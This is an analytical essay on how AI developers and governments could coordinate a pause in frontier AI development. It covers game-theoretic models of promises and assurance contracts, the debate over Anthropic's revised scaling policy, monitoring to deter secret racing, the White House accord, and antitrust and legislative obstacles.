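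Suppose developers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose A binds itself to do whatever B does, and B chooses first. B gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses, and A does too. A has given up the chance to get 4, but it gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if both raced.

If A can revise its promise after B has paused, B has to worry that A will race. As in the assurance game, B then pauses only if it is more than two-thirds sure that A will keep its word. A can raise B's confidence by accepting a penalty for breaking the promise. A would gain 1 by racing, so any penalty worth more than 1, such as a fine or the loss of valued staff, would make keeping the promise its better option.

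An unconditional promise to pause would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, because B would race and get 4. It would work in the assurance game, because B could count on A to pause and would get 3 by joining it but only 2 by racing. Adding "if others do" protects A in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game B must now trust A to recognise that B has paused. If the chance of that is below two-thirds, B does better to race, even though both want a joint pause and A is honest.

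### What the change cost Anthropic in trust

The main penalty for breaking Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was that people would be angry and trust the company less, since the promise carried no fine. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued in April 2026 that Anthropic had broken its promise and should face that penalty, even if dropping the promise was the right decision. He thought the change made future coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between labs and governments.

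Mowshowitz's evidence was mostly about how people at Anthropic had described the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company "to a mast". When an earlier critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Mowshowitz also saw a pattern, since many people had once understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and it had done so anyway. He concluded that the company now had no commitments, "only statements of intent".

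The defence is that Anthropic had always described the policy as revisable, and revised it openly before breaking it. Mowshowitz credited the company for its openness. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, added that no version had defined "commitment", and that many staff could follow discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025. He also thought it useful to try out strict rules voluntarily, because a company can drop a bad rule more easily than a legislature can repeal one. But he conceded that Anthropic's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the promises look much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

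This answers the charge of dishonesty well, but it does not restore the promise's effect on rivals. They need to know what Anthropic will do when keeping its word would hurt its interests, and the company has now shown that it may change the policy first. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, described the revision as an attempt to learn which firm commitments had the most leverage. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

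Anger also penalizes companies unevenly. One reader of Mowshowitz's post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. If companies are punished only for breaking promises, the safest course is to make none.

A company could keep the right to revise its policy and still offer rivals some assurance by promising advance notice of any change. If a promise to pause could lapse only three months after a public announcement, a rival that had paused in response would have three months to prepare. Anthropic could probably have done this, since by Thomas's account many staff had seen drafts close to the final policy for at least that long.

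### How willing developers get stuck

Even developers that keep their promises can fail to pause together. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to each of three developers, A, B and C, while racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and pausing while either rival races is worth 0. Each therefore promises to pause once it is at least two-thirds sure that both rivals will.

Suppose three developers each publish a promise to pause if the other two do. The promise makes rivals 60 per cent sure that a developer will pause, and seeing it pause makes them 95 per cent sure that it will stay paused. If nobody has paused, each developer is only 36 per cent sure that both rivals will (0.6 × 0.6), so all three race. If all three have paused, each is about 90 per cent sure that both rivals will stay paused (0.95 × 0.95), so they all do. Both outcomes are stable, and every developer keeps its promise in both.

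The standard of evidence determines how hard it is to get from the race to the pause.

| How sure each developer must be of both rivals | What it takes to start a joint pause |
|---|---|
| Up to 36% | Published promises are enough |
| 36–57% | One developer must pause first |
| 57–90% | Two developers must pause first |
| Above 90% | Nothing works, and an existing joint pause falls apart |

At the two-thirds standard, no one would follow a single developer that paused to set an example. B would be 95 per cent sure of A but only 60 per cent sure of C, so it would be 57 per cent sure of both, which is below the standard. In one of its scenarios, Anthropic's current policy calls for "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, which probably puts its standard near the bottom of the table.

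A lower standard would end the deadlock, but a developer that paused at 36 per cent would be accepting a 64 per cent chance that at least one rival kept racing. The developers could instead make their promises more believable. If publishing a promise made the others 71 per cent sure that it would be kept, instead of 60 per cent, only one developer would have to pause first, and at 82 per cent none would.

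### Moving first, matching and signing together

A developer can reduce the risk of going first by pausing for a fixed period. If the payoffs above are monthly, a developer that pauses alone for six weeks loses 3, at 2 a month. If its rivals then join it for a year, it gains 12. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in four, compared with two-thirds for an open-ended pause. This calculation leaves out any lasting loss of position, so it suits a pause shorter than the developer's lead.

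Schelling suggested dividing a promise into instalments. If two people each agree to give a large sum to charity on condition that the other does, each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they pay in many small amounts, each risks little money to test the other's good faith. Developers could similarly renew a joint pause every two weeks, so that a cheated developer would lose only two weeks before it could respond.

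A developer can also promise to match its rivals, but the result depends heavily on how it matches them. Suppose one company waits 14 days before using a new model in its research, as Anthropic now does, and two others don't wait at all. If each adopts the shorter of its two rivals' waits, all three end up with no wait. If each adopts the average, they settle at just under five days, and if each adopts the longer wait, all three reach 14 days. Matching can spread existing restraint, but none of these rules produces a wait longer than 14 days.

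An assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough parties have signed, deals with the deadlock more directly. Crowdfunding works the same way when a campaign charges its backers only if it reaches its target. If A, B and C sign a contract that takes effect only when all three have signed, none of them risks pausing alone. A developer that refuses gets 2, while one that signs gets 3 if the others sign and 2 if they don't, so it never loses by signing. This also works in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the contract includes a penalty for any signer that races afterwards.

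It is hard to decide how many companies must sign before the contract takes effect. If everyone must sign, one reckless company can block it. If two of the three are enough, a company that would rather race against paused rivals has a reason to stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing about two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals, had joined. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement could similarly set its threshold by share of computing power and limit outsiders' access to chips.

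### What deters a secret advance

A contract to pause also needs a way to detect cheating, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can gain a lasting lead by racing secretly. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much monitoring a pause between two countries would need. In its main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that races undetected while the other pauses gets 3.2, and the country it deceives gets 0.6.

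Monitoring produces proof of cheating at random times, at a steady average rate. The proof is useful only if it arrives within the response window, the time the deceived country has to act before it loses its position. That country can then resume development, which leaves both with 1. If *c* is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating does not pay when

3.2(1 − c) + 1 × c ≤ 2.5, or c ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32 per cent.

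Deterrence can work without near-certain detection. With a 12-month window, monitoring that would take 31 months on average to find proof is enough. But the threat to resume must also be believable, as it is in this example, because the deceived country gets a payoff of 1 by resuming and only 0.6 by waiting.

More intensive monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. With the costs assumed in the example, the window must be at least 6.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating in a shorter window would cost more than 1.5.

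The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. Their models stay the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and makes the same progress in less time. The follower's catch-up time, which sets the window here, falls from 12 months to 6.9 months by month 18.9. After that, the countries would no longer agree to continue the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time to find proof must be no more than | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring (1 without an agreement) |
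|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents cooperation from starting. If the deceived country needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the countries also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable to both, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

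The date depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and the model's own estimates of danger lead to a different result. Under those estimates, racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, so a deceived leader would rather keep waiting than join a race. Its threat to resume becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A very dangerous race can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce.

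Monitoring that deters a rational government may still fail to stop one that cheats anyway. With the least monitoring needed for deterrence, such a government would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require monitoring six times as intensive, which would cost each country 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains. Even with perfect deterrence, both countries will still race if each expects the other to, as in the example with three developers.

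The main advantage of an agreed pause over a unilateral one is that it can last longer. In the model, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the risk of catastrophe to 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent from a pause by the leader alone. But a leader pausing alone would lose its lead if it paused for longer.

Companies in the same country are more alike than the two countries in this example, which shortens the window. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the assumed cost of monitoring. But a company can admit inspectors more easily than a rival state can. If that halved the cost, an agreement could at least begin.

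### Evaluators, a letter and an accord

Embedded evaluators were the closest thing to such monitoring that companies had adopted by late 2026. They are outsiders who check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and called their presence the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They had begun work at Anthropic by November.

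Letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is a sensible first step because it gives away little of the company's lead. The evaluators can tell OpenAI whether Anthropic is slowing down, which helps rivals act on a conditional promise. But they can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing, so Anthropic's ability to check its own conditions still depends on what its rivals let outsiders see.

Outside reviewers have already reported a finding unfavorable to Anthropic. In November, METR found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so a rival deciding whether to pause would have to trust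 METR for much of the finding.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter showed that many people inside the companies would welcome a joint slowdown, which may make each company's promises more believable. But it was not an assurance contract, since no number of signatures would have obliged any company to slow down.

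The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, did involve the companies themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team test whether that monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

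The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could pass its audits while moving as fast as it can. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

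The accord could still help a later agreement. If the outside auditors also measured how much computing power each company devoted to capability research, they could verify compliance with a common limit. The signatories could negotiate that limit at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold on safety standards. But US antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on how much to produce.

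### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, applies to competitors that jointly limit their output. Courts usually treat such agreements as illegal without weighing their benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this rule to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others also pause similar work.

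The antitrust risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. If each pauses by its own choice, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, there is a considerable risk that it would be illegal in itself, without a court weighing its benefits. If each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to stop, a court might still see a joint limit on output, but the developers would have a better argument that the court should weigh the benefits. If a law requires the pause, complying does not violate antitrust law.

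An assurance contract is the most direct way to end the deadlock, but it also carries the most legal risk for the companies that sign it. Published promises to match a rival's restraint are probably safer as long as nobody negotiates them, because courts have not treated merely following a competitor's lead as a conspiracy. A supportive statement from the government might not be enough to protect a contract, because state attorneys general and private parties can also sue.

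OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead thinks that stopping alone would probably be legal, but that arranging to help the other company might amount to an illegal agreement. The charter also doesn't define which projects qualify or what counts as close, so a rival can't tell when OpenAI would have to keep its promise.

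Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Critics suspect the companies' motives, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An exemption limited to verified safety measures and open to government inspection would meet part of this concern, but it would still have to prevent companies from using a pause to keep prices high or shut out newcomers.

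### Amodei's legislation and the charge of capture

A law would avoid the antitrust problem and, with large enough penalties, make racing unattractive even in a prisoner's dilemma. In November Amodei proposed one based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Under its speed limit, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in research when it acts alone, but it would wait 60 to 90 days under a law that also bound its rivals. The longer wait would be a legal obligation that Anthropic could not revise by itself. A US law would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei also wants talks with China on AI safety and continued export controls on chips.

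Some less dramatic rules could also help. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic framework with fines for false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and evaluators who have no financial ties to the company. The framework would also rate and assign evaluators so that a company couldn't choose the most lenient one. These rules make a company's statements about its own conduct more reliable without slowing anyone down. In the example with three developers, a rise in confidence from 60 to 71 per cent was enough for one developer's pause to get the others to join.

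David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The worry has some basis. A rich company can afford audits and long reports more easily than a small one can, and a rule that slows everyone equally helps preserve the leader's position.

Amodei's proposals are evidence against part of the charge. He wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company trying to escape strict regulation would probably ask for the opposite. The speed limit would also most restrict companies whose new models are good enough to speed up research, which include Anthropic.

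His reply is less convincing on whether smaller competitors would be safe. Lawmakers could protect them by applying the expensive rules only to developers above a high threshold of computing power or capability. Lawmakers would also have reason to compare any bill's text with the November essay, because Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have overridden parts of state law.
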